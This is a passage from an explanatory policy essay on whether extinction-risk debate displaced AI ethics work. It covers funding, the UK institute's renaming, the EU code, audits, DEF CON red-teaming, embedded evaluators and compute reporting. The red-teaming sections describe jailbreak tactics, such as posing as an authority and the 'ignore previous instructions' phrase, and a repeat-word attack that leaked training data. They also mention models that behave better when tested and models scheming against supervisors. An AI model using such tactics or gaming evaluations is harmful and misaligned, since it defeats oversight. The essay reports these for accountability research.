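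Pledges to fund work on present harms also grew. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to such work, without saying by when. In October 2025 MacArthur and nine other foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million plan focused on how AI affects areas such as work, education and democracy.

On the safety side, Open Philanthropy invited proposals in February 2025 for about $40 million of technical research. That sum cannot be compared year by year with the foundations' pledges, because it was one donor's programme, ten donors made each pledge, and a grant for schools may have little to do with bias. But the grants and pledges make it hard to believe that ethics organisations lost their donors to work on extinction risk.

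Nobody knows what the foundations would have given without the extinction debate. They may have given more because of it, since a pledge timed for the opening of the Bletchley summit looks like a response. Private donors are also unlikely to have diverted money from one subject to the other, because Ford would probably not have funded alignment and Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded workers' rights. Diversion is a greater danger when a single organisation with limited staff has to cover both subjects, as the British government's institute did.

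### The British institute drops bias

The institute owed its existence to worry about extreme risks. The British government founded it at the time of Bletchley, and the early plans included present harms all the same. UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised tests for every risk from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely". The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set four priorities for testing:

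- abilities that criminals or attackers could misuse
- effects on society, including biased outputs, privacy harms and systemic discrimination
- the strength of the safeguards on AI systems
- loss of control

In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead its work on societal impacts. By then, worry about catastrophe had given researchers a new place in government to study bias.

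On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government wrote in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse.

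Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament, in the statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed both systemic discrimination and loss of control. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He added that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. But Hoes and Gilardi's participants had put bias among the most pressing risks of AI.

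Three explanations for the change are possible, and the documents support them unequally.

If talk of extinction had led the institute to drop its work on bias, loss of control should have received more attention, but the press release does not mention it. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought that the institute had stopped looking at runaway AI as well as bias. That was an overstatement, because Kyle's letter warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". But he put this warning last, after weapons, crime and economic growth.

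The government gave national security as its reason, and its new partners, such as the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, are consistent with that. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) also described a turn towards defence. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported similar complaints of a pivot from safety to national security.

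Meyer favoured a political explanation. The announcement came days after Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and weeks after Trump had rescinded Biden's order. Ruling out work on "bias or freedom of speech" would please the new American administration, and security alone does not explain why the government needed to do so publicly. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic that ministers hoped would help the economy grow.

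Security and politics therefore explain most of the change, though extinction talk may have helped indirectly. Safety researchers had spent years telling governments to rank AI's dangers by severity, and Kyle justified the new remit by saying that the institute should study "the most serious risks". A minister who wanted to drop bias for other reasons could use the same reasoning.

The AI Security Institute kept some of its work on society. In late 2026 it was still featuring its research on how AI models persuade people, a subject that its founding paper had listed beside bias. Persuasion by a hostile state can be a security problem, but a biased hiring tool is harder to describe as one.

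### Discrimination in the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose AI models that carry "systemic risk". To help companies comply before formal standards exist, the European Commission organised the drafting of a voluntary code of practice, and nearly 1,000 organisations and experts took part. An important decision was which risks developers should assess under the code.

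*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) follows the list of systemic risks through four drafts. The first draft named six, including large-scale discrimination. The drafters then split the list into two tiers. Dangers such as nuclear weapons and loss of oversight stayed in the main tier, while discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights moved to a second tier of "additional risks for consideration". In the third draft, of March 2025, they changed this wording to "potential consideration", which made the second tier sound even more optional.

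The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the AI Act itself names harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of systemic risk. Later that month, a group of organisations and researchers protested the change in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), and answered three reasons that people had given for it.

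The first reason was that companies already had safety frameworks, so a code that resembled them would be easy to follow. The letter's signatories replied that only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias.

The second reason was that discrimination arises when somebody builds a product on a model, so whoever builds the product should deal with it. The signatories answered that training also affects how a model treats people, and that the Act makes developers responsible for risks throughout. Both sides have a point. As with the invented hiring tool, the result depends partly on the employer. But before any employer uses a model, its developer can give it pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and see which ones it prefers.

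The third reason was a legal reading of the Act, under which systemic risks are only those that come from unusually powerful capabilities. The signatories thought this reading was wrong, and the politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission with the same concern.

The final version, published on 10 July 2025, dropped the two tiers and now counts fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk that developers must consider. Torchio and Goodgeri welcome this but note that the code still does not name discrimination. They also write that the final text no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. That overstates the change, because an appendix still requires every signatory to assess four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

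The compulsory list includes a danger that has never happened but leaves out a harm with decades of evidence. This is a very clear example of what critics object to, though the list alone doesn't show the reason for the choice.

The people most worried about extinction do not seem to have pushed discrimination out. The Future Society and Pour Demain, two groups that also work on risks from advanced AI, signed the protest letter. Torchio and Goodgeri, who want the Commission to add discrimination, thank experts from Pour Demain and the Future of Life Institute.

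Companies had a stronger motive. Large foreign firms repeatedly threatened not to sign a strict code, and American officials lobbied against it. The letter's signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the code so that more companies would join. Other provisions disappeared too, including protection for whistleblowers, which safety researchers had as much reason as anyone to want. If extinction talk had been driving the process, the safety provisions would probably have grown as the rights provisions shrank.

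Some in industry made the opposite complaint. Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, objected in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, to risks defined outside an established scientific consensus.

Deregulation explains why the code became weaker, but it explains less well why the drafters kept loss of control as a risk and dropped discrimination. The first reason in the letter explains that choice best. The companies' frameworks dealt mainly with catastrophic risks because the safety community had spent years working out what such a framework should contain. When the drafters needed something companies would accept, those risks already had thresholds and tests.

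### What is left of the argument

The argument that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms now looks weak as a claim about what individuals worry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against it, but says they do not settle questions about agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

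The strongest remaining argument that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms concerns institutions. A government office can examine only a few risks properly, and its officials prefer risks that come with a test, a threshold and an expert to call. Work on catastrophic risk, much of it funded by donors and AI companies, has supplied all three. When officials are pressed to do less, they keep those risks and leave bias to somebody else, who may have no budget for it. This can happen even if everyone involved thinks bias is important.

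Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made part of this case in Scientific American in 2023, writing that policy should rest on relevant research but that too much AI research came from corporate laboratories or from academics with industry money. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to countries. It argues that rich countries' fear of extinction encourages investment while playing down harm in poorer ones, such as the misinformation campaigns that Kenya suffered before chatbots existed. The paper doesn't show that the fear caused the investment, and Swoboda and colleagues' point about ChatGPT also applies here.

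There are two good objections to the institutional version of the argument. First, experts on bias were available. The ethics community had its own conferences and a long record of audits, and British officials named bias as a priority in 2023, so they cannot have dropped it for lack of expertise. Second, removing extinction from the debate might not have helped. Without it, Britain might never have founded the institute, and companies that resisted assessing discrimination would presumably have resisted just as hard. Politicians also heard the critics. A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

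So the institutional version is plausible for the EU's code, where discrimination lost its place to risks that suited existing frameworks, and much less so for the British institute. Several kinds of evidence would help confirm it:

- Records of the code's drafting. Emails or minutes might show whether the drafters demoted discrimination because companies objected, because they thought it legally out of scope, or because they had no test for it. Only the last would support the argument.
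- Staff and budgets. If the British institute moved people from societal impacts to loss of control, that would count for the argument. If they went to the criminal misuse team, it would count for national security. The size of the Fairness Innovation Challenge would show whether "elsewhere" meant much.
- An experiment with officials. Researchers could give regulators a fixed budget to divide among AI risks, after briefing half of them on extinction. Unlike the participants who rated everything on a scale, they would have to take money from one risk to give it to another.
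- Comparisons between governments. If extinction talk crowds out present harms, governments that took it up should have done less about discrimination afterwards than similar governments that did not. The comparison would have to allow for changes of ruling party, since Trump's return did more to American policy on bias than any open letter.

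## Have tests, audits and incident reports served both sides?

Bias and loss of control would compete less for officials' time if one measure dealt with both. A shared intervention is a measure that both communities have asked for, or that each has used for its own purpose. Use is better evidence that a measure serves both sides, because signing a letter in favour of it takes almost no effort.

The two communities can also share measures to different degrees. They might use one test to answer both communities' questions. A company might instead publish two unrelated tests in one document. Or the communities might run their own tests under the same rule about what outsiders may examine.

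### Audits of face-analysis software

In an audit, someone, preferably an outsider, checks an AI system or its developer against a stated standard. One of the best-known audits, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face in a photograph is a man's or a woman's. It used photographs of members of parliament from African and European countries, sorted by sex and by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. The programs were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A buyer who saw only a program's overall accuracy would have missed this gap.

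Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, checked whether publishing the first audit's results had changed anything. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, whose programs were in that audit, had all released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, did much worse, misclassifying 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively.

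Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may have been improving too, from an even worse start. But it would be a strange coincidence if three companies all fixed the same fault within months of an embarrassing publication for reasons unrelated to it.

Ethics researchers objected to more than inaccuracy. Making the software accurate does not help someone who thinks the police should not classify passers-by at all. Safety researchers had no use for the error rates, but they could use the practice of letting outsiders test a company's product and publish what they find.

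### New York's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using automated software to choose candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares groups' selection rates as the four-fifths rule does. The ratio for the invented hiring tool would be 0.6.

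The law sets no minimum score, so an employer could publish the 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it would risk a lawsuit under other laws. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that penalties start at $500 and that the audits cover race, ethnicity and sex. An audit could therefore find no bias in a tool that rejected every disabled applicant.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls New York City's Local Law 144 the most developed audit mandate, but cites a count of only nineteen published audits in its first six months. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody can say how many of the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. A company can conclude that the law doesn't apply because a recruiter makes the decision and the software only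 helps.

Some existing audits may miss bias. When a hiring tool scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The shares are equal, so the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 40, and 32 of those are men, men's chance of an interview is 16% and women's is 4%. The audit never calculates that ratio, which is 0.25. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias. They work for Holistic AI, which sells audits, but anyone can check the arithmetic. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose firm also audits, report two more problems in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*: unreliable data and narrow demographic categories.

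Safety researchers did not campaign for the law and have not used its results, so it isn't a shared intervention. But it is worth studying for anyone designing a compulsory safety audit, because an AI company allowed to decide whether its own model was dangerous enough to need an audit could avoid one in the same way.

### What auditors need to see

Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial face-analysis programs without special access. They submitted photographs and compared the programs' answers with the correct ones. Auditors call this black-box access, because they see the inputs and outputs but nothing in between.

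Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little for a powerful model, and describe two further kinds of access:

- White-box access covers the model's weights and inner calculations. With these an auditor can calculate which inputs are likely to break the safeguards instead of guessing. The auditor can also train a copy a little further, to find out whether an ability the model seems to lack is only hidden.
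- Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the code, the documentation and the company's own test results, which help an auditor decide where to look.

The case for more access is strongest for loss of control. A model that refuses 10,000 dangerous requests may still grant the next one. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and if they behave better because of it, their outputs are a poor guide to what they will do later.

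It is weaker for the hiring tool, where the harm is in the outputs. A tester can submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and count the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box access gives concrete evidence about the system itself, is easy to repeat, and carries fewer risks than giving auditors access to the model's internals. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

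Understanding present harms sometimes requires more than examining a system's outputs. The pneumonia software's dangerous advice about asthma, for example, made sense only to someone who knew how the hospital had treated those patients. In their 2023 reply to the pause letter, Gebru and colleagues also asked companies to disclose training data and model design.

Both communities have therefore asked for access to more than a model's outputs, though they want access to different things. The paper by Casper and colleagues also bridged the two communities. It appeared at FAccT, and its authors include David Krueger, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety evaluator Apollo Research. A common rule on access could serve both communities even if they ran different tests.

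### DEF CON, August 2023

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and AI companies borrowed the practice from computer security. At the hacker convention DEF CON in Las Vegas, 2,244 people red-teamed eight language models over two and a half days. One participant, 11-year-old Jacob Kuchinsky, got detailed directions to a volcano that does not exist. Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and the convention's AI Village organised the event. According to their summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), participants held over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics in four categories: factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity.

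Participants chose a challenge, tried to make an anonymous model fail, and submitted the conversations that they thought had worked. Judges then decided. ITPro Today gives the shares that the judges accepted:

| Challenge | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 76% |
| Give false geographical information | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number or hand over control of a network | Over 50% |
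| Give false legal information | 45% |
| Favour a minority group while refusing the same for a majority | 40% |
| Say that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| Excuse a human rights violation | 20% |

These figures cover only conversations that people had already picked out as successes, so they do not show that the models were more secure against bias than against theft. Bias is also harder to judge, whereas a credit card number can be checked quickly. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, one participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought the model was only describing what doctors do for society. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, thought it was ranking people, because "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly".

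The ethics community had good reason to want the event. The organisers based its challenges on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, written by the event's sponsor, the White House science office. Carlos Moreno, who leads a non-profit in Tulsa, asked a model about William H. Murray, a politician in early Oklahoma. It praised his supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist laws. Shivaram (2023), in *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers*, reports that Kelsey Davis, also from Tulsa, who had come to find racism in the models, was elated to see a blatant example on the screen.

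None of the reported challenges involved weapons of mass destruction or an agent that resists control, so the safety community's main fears were mostly missing. Cem Anil, who works on alignment at Anthropic, told a reporter that red-teaming still mattered because people should practise on models that were not yet capable of catastrophic harm, before mistakes had serious consequences. Mislove (2023) also supported red-teaming in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, writing for the White House that outside testers find bias, discrimination and privacy problems as well as dangers to safety and security.

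DEF CON was mostly several separate tests held at one event, but one finding should interest both sides. Technical tricks did badly, and the standard one of telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 tries. Starting from a false claim or posing as an authority worked much better. One contestant convinced a model that the First Amendment includes a "right to violence" by claiming to be a historian with a doctorate. An attacker therefore needs no special skill, and an ordinary user with a prejudice may get it confirmed without attempting an attack.

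The event changed less than the audit of face-analysis software because the models were anonymous. Readers could not tell which company's model had done badly, so no company had to explain its results. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village, said the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like".

Others have used the format to address one side's concerns at a time. *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), by IMDA, the government agency that runs the contest, describes a first round in which people from nine Asian countries looked for harmful stereotypes in English and regional languages. In the 2026 round, which involved 14 countries, participants looked for leaks of private data instead. In the United States, Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance jointly published the report *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin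 and colleagues, 2025).

### Protection for testers and a way to report flaws

DEF CON's participants had permission, but a researcher who tries the same thing without it may break the company's terms of use, which usually forbid attempts to get harmful output. The company can close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. The risk is the same whether the researcher is looking for racist answers or instructions for a weapon.

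In March 2024 *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed that companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith and reporting faults responsibly. More than 100 people signed an accompanying open letter, including the computer scientist Percy Liang, the journalist Julia Angwin and Deborah Raji, who led the follow-up on face analysis. The proposal's co-authors included both specialists in breaking models' safeguards and Reid Southen, a film artist whose account Midjourney had closed after he showed that its image generator reproduced scenes from copyrighted films.

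The idea of paying people to report flaws also came from the ethics side. The Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, published a report on "bug bounties" for algorithmic harms, drawing on the way software companies reward hackers who report security holes. In August 2024 DEF CON tried something similar on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants could look for any kind of fault, and they earned money by showing that the institute's documentation described the model wrongly. A panel from the institute decided which claims to accept. The UK AI Safety Institute, which was founded out of worry about extreme risks, provided sample code that helped participants get started, according to *To Err is AI* (2024), an account of the event.

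In 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and another large group, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, a programme at each company to receive reports and legally protect the people who send them, and a way to pass reports on to other developers whose models may have the same flaw. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and others had found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print pieces of its training text, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Without a common channel, researchers who find a flaw like that must work out whom else to warn.

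The flaw Carlini and the others found is a good argument for sharing, because it was already harming the people whose details leaked and was found with the kind of attack that safety researchers study. Carlini, Chowdhury, Liang and Alondra Nelson, the former White House official, all backed the 2025 proposal.

Protection for testers is therefore the clearest common rule on access, because people on both sides asked for it and a single promise would cover both. Bias researchers with only an ordinary account need that promise more than safety evaluators, who often have an invitation from the company. The promise would not give anyone access to a model's weights or training data.

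### Two halves of a system card

Developers usually release a model with a system card that describes the tests done on it. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 discusses stereotyping and unequal quality of service. It also reports a test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help.

In a standard bias test in such documents, a model reads about an ambiguous scene, such as a man and a woman who have both applied for an engineering job, and has to say which of them is bad at maths. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that names the woman loses a mark. The test measures something real, but a model could get every question right and still rank women's CVs lower, because answering test questions is a different task from ranking 400 applicants.

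System cards are the clearest example of one document that contains tests for both sides. Their dangerous-capability tests are unrelated to near-term harms, and people on each side can read their half and skip the other.

The two sides' concerns may also get different treatment. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of whether the model could work alone for long periods, scheme, deceive its supervisors, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. The examples it lists include no outside test for bias. If only the company checks the bias results, readers have less reason to trust them.

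### Evaluators inside the companies

By 2026 some safety researchers thought that even good outside tests came too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators usually see a model shortly before its release, but that some of the worst loss-of-control risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. It cites the paper by Casper and colleagues, so an argument about audits that appeared at FAccT became part of the case for putting safety evaluators inside companies.

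In September 2026 Anthropic promised such evaluators and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun to get employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six people and Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require redactions and decides what falls within the permitted categories. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI named its four evaluators in November.

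| Company | Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess the risks of Anthropic's models |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Attack models, assess alignment, test safeguards |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Check whether models secretly work against their developers |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study what happens inside a model during training |
| OpenAI | METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning |
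| OpenAI | Transluce | Check whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |

None of these tasks is about discrimination, surveillance or labour abuse. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the work as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The task closest to a present harm is about manipulation. Transluce studies child safety in other work, and Anthropic says that Accenture will draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI, so either could widen its work. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell took a job as an ethics researcher after Google fired her.

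Embedded evaluators could do useful work on present harms. They might test a model for hiring bias with pairs of CVs months before its release, while the company could still change the training, or check how the company obtained its data and what it did about users' complaints. But somebody would also have to examine the employers who use the model, which the evaluators could not do from inside the company.

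For now, the evaluators serve the safety community, which asked for them, and have produced nothing the ethics community could use. A rule giving evaluators access could serve both communities if governments adopt one and write it to admit bias auditors on the same terms. Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as the date for a proposal on how governments might support such evaluators.

### Can a company pass an audit without changing?

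A company can display an audit as a sign of safety, and critics on both sides worry that the public will get nothing more. The Algorithmic Justice League's summary of *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) says that audits have grown popular but "remain poorly defined". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which raises the possibility of security theatre in its subtitle, examined six exercises and found that industry teams do not disclose all their methods.

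Local Law 144 gives this objection solid support. An employer can satisfy the law in full with a terrible ratio and no change to its tool. The embedded evaluators give it some support too:

- Money. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI.
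- Staff. OpenAI must approve the people whom Transluce sends.
- Publication. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.
- Conversation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complaining that nobody gets access to OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to staff.

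Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. Some of the limits are reasonable. A company has to protect details that would help people steal a model, and a short delay in publication lets it fix a security hole before criminals read about it.

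Audits can also bring companies pressure and unwelcome publicity. Three new products followed Buolamwini and Gebru's results within months. In November 2026 METR reported how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to NPR, the findings alarmed people in the field, some of whom called for new regulation.

The difference seems to be who controls the result. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the companies, named them, and put them all through the same test. At DEF CON the organisers hid the companies' names. In New York each employer posts its audit on its own website. The embedded evaluators are examining different things at different companies, so nobody will be able to use their reports to rank OpenAI against Anthropic. In October Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made a similar complaint about inconsistent methods.

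Bias auditors and safety evaluators both face a trade-off between access and freedom to publish. Outsiders who ask no permission can publish anything but see only a system's outputs, while insiders see much more but must negotiate what they can say. Transluce plans to report the conditions it worked under according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and to say publicly when OpenAI refused an important request. The trade-off remains, but readers will know how much the evaluator could see. New York could ask its bias auditors to do the same.

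### Which harms do incident reports catch?

Unlike audits and tests, which look for harm that may happen, incident reports record harm that has happened or nearly did. Both communities wanted incident reports. In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked governments to keep such records, and the ethics community had always relied on documented cases.

The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020, draws mainly on news stories. Anyone can submit one, and editors decide whether an AI system played a part in harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. The database includes the COMPAS risk scores, Amazon's abandoned recruiting software that marked women down, and the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. A sociologist and an engineer could both start from the same entry, which makes the database one of the few resources that suit both.

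Its gaps come from its sources. A reporter can write about a wrongful arrest because the arrested person knows it happened, but a woman rejected by the hypothetical hiring tool never learns why, so she has no story to tell. ProPublica needed thousands of court records to find the pattern in Broward County. Events inside AI companies can also escape notice, as the Medicare breach did for weeks.

Legal reporting duties should reveal some incidents that the press can't. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, and makers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, have a similar duty. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and severe disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, including the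 right not to suffer discrimination. State laws in the US, by contrast, mostly limit the duty to catastrophic dangers from the largest developers. Embedded evaluators may add another route, since Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can report incidents too.

Both communities can therefore use the European definition, at least on paper. In practice it works better for harms that happen at an identifiable time. A server breach has a date and a log file, but a biased hiring tool doesn't break down on any particular day, so its maker may honestly have nothing to report. Regulators could narrow that gap by treating a very low ratio in a compulsory bias audit as an incident, which New York's law does not do.

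## Has reporting of training compute served both sides?

Companies file incident reports after something has gone wrong, but they can report training compute before they release a model or even begin training it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten, such as 10^26. Safety researchers want the figure because it gives early warning of a powerful model. People concerned with energy, carbon, water or market power want it because the operations require electricity, cooling and money. In principle, compute reporting could serve both groups well, but the public has seen very few of the figures, and neither group can answer its main question from the number alone.

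### Counting the operations

A developer can calculate training compute from the design of the model. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, a language model uses each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, for about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

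$$6 \times 405\text{ billion} \times 15.6\text{ trillion} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This agrees with the total that Meta published.

Most companies keep both inputs secret, so outsiders usually estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

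Regulators like training compute as a measure because, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) explains, it is easy to quantify and roughly tracks a model's capabilities and possible risks. Companies also have to reserve chips in advance, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before there is a model to evaluate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, treats a compute threshold as one regulatory tool among many, insufficient by itself.

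The ethics community has less use for that kind of filter. The formula that scored defendants in Broward County needed almost no compute, and a small hiring tool can reject as many women as a large one. The community cares about compute partly because of the energy that large models use, which Gebru and her colleagues criticised in the Stochastic Parrots paper, and also because training compute shows who can afford to compete.

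### What the American order and the EU's law ask for

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Their developers had to report to the Commerce Department on training, protection against theft, and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order did not require reports of energy use, though a cluster's location and size would have helped officials estimate it.

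The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. The first to do so, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, a month after the order ended.

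The EU's AI Act requires both kinds of information. Developers of general-purpose models must document the compute and time used for training, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they do not know the energy consumption, they may estimate it from the compute. Openly released models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the EU's AI Office and take on the extra duties that the code of practice explains. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, and a developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not justify it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

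| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 for systemic risk |
| Compute information | Training activities, and the location and size of large clusters | Operations used and training time |
| Energy information | None | Known or estimated consumption |
| Who can see it | US Commerce Department | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
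| What the public gets | No company reports | Neither figure |
| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists a published summary of each model's training content among developers' duties. Artists and writers can use these summaries to look for their own work, but energy researchers have no right to the compute and electricity figures. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

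A separate EU rule makes large data centres report their energy and water use. Those reports cover whole data centres, and a single one may be used to train several models while also answering questions for millions of customers.

### From 10^26 operations to tonnes of carbon

Suppose a company reports that it used 10^26 operations to train a model, and an energy researcher wants to know how much carbon dioxide the training produced. The researcher first has to know which chip the company used. Nvidia's H100, which Meta used for Llama 3.1, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format common in training.

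Real training runs are slower, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours for its 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which works out at about 35% of the H100's top speed. At the same rate, the reported model would need:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.35 \times 3600} \approx 80\text{ million chip-hours}$$

A company with 20,000 of these chips would need about five and a half months.

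Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would use up to 56 gigawatt-hours. Their servers also power processors, memory and fans, and Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Servers usually draw less than their maximum, but the building needs extra power for cooling. If these two effects roughly balance out at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, training uses 100 gigawatt-hours, about what 10,000 American homes use in a year.

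The emissions depend on the electricity grid. French electricity comes mostly from nuclear power and causes roughly 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour over the life of the power stations. Poland still burns a lot of coal, and its figure is roughly 600 grams. The same training run would therefore cause about 5,000 tonnes in France and 60,000 tonnes in Poland.

| Step | Estimate | Information needed besides the reported 10^26 |
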